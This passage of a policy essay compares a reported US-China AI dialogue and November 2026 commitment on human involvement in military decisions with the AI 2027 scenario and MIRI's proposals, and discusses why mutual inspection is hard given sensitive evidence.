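Washington and Beijing have set up a regular AI dialogue and reportedly agreed in November 2026 to keep people involved in military decisions. Both steps came earlier than the talks in *AI 2027*, where the governments reject or fail to complete a deal in late 2027. They resemble the first step in MIRI's proposed sequence, but the reported commitments do not include the chip tracking and confidential reports that would follow. It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face made the two governments more willing to cooperate.

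A dialogue, like the drafters' early steps, would suit both governments in any of the four games, and keeping humans involved in military decisions would not slow research. Agreeing to admit inspectors or to stop a training run would be stronger evidence that a government preferred mutual restraint to a race.

Inspectors would handle evidence that could help a rival, a problem METR has already met on a small scale. Anthropic said it redacted evidence that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and readers who trust METR can rely on them. Washington and Beijing have no inspector that both trust in that way, and each would have more to lose if the other side got the evidence.
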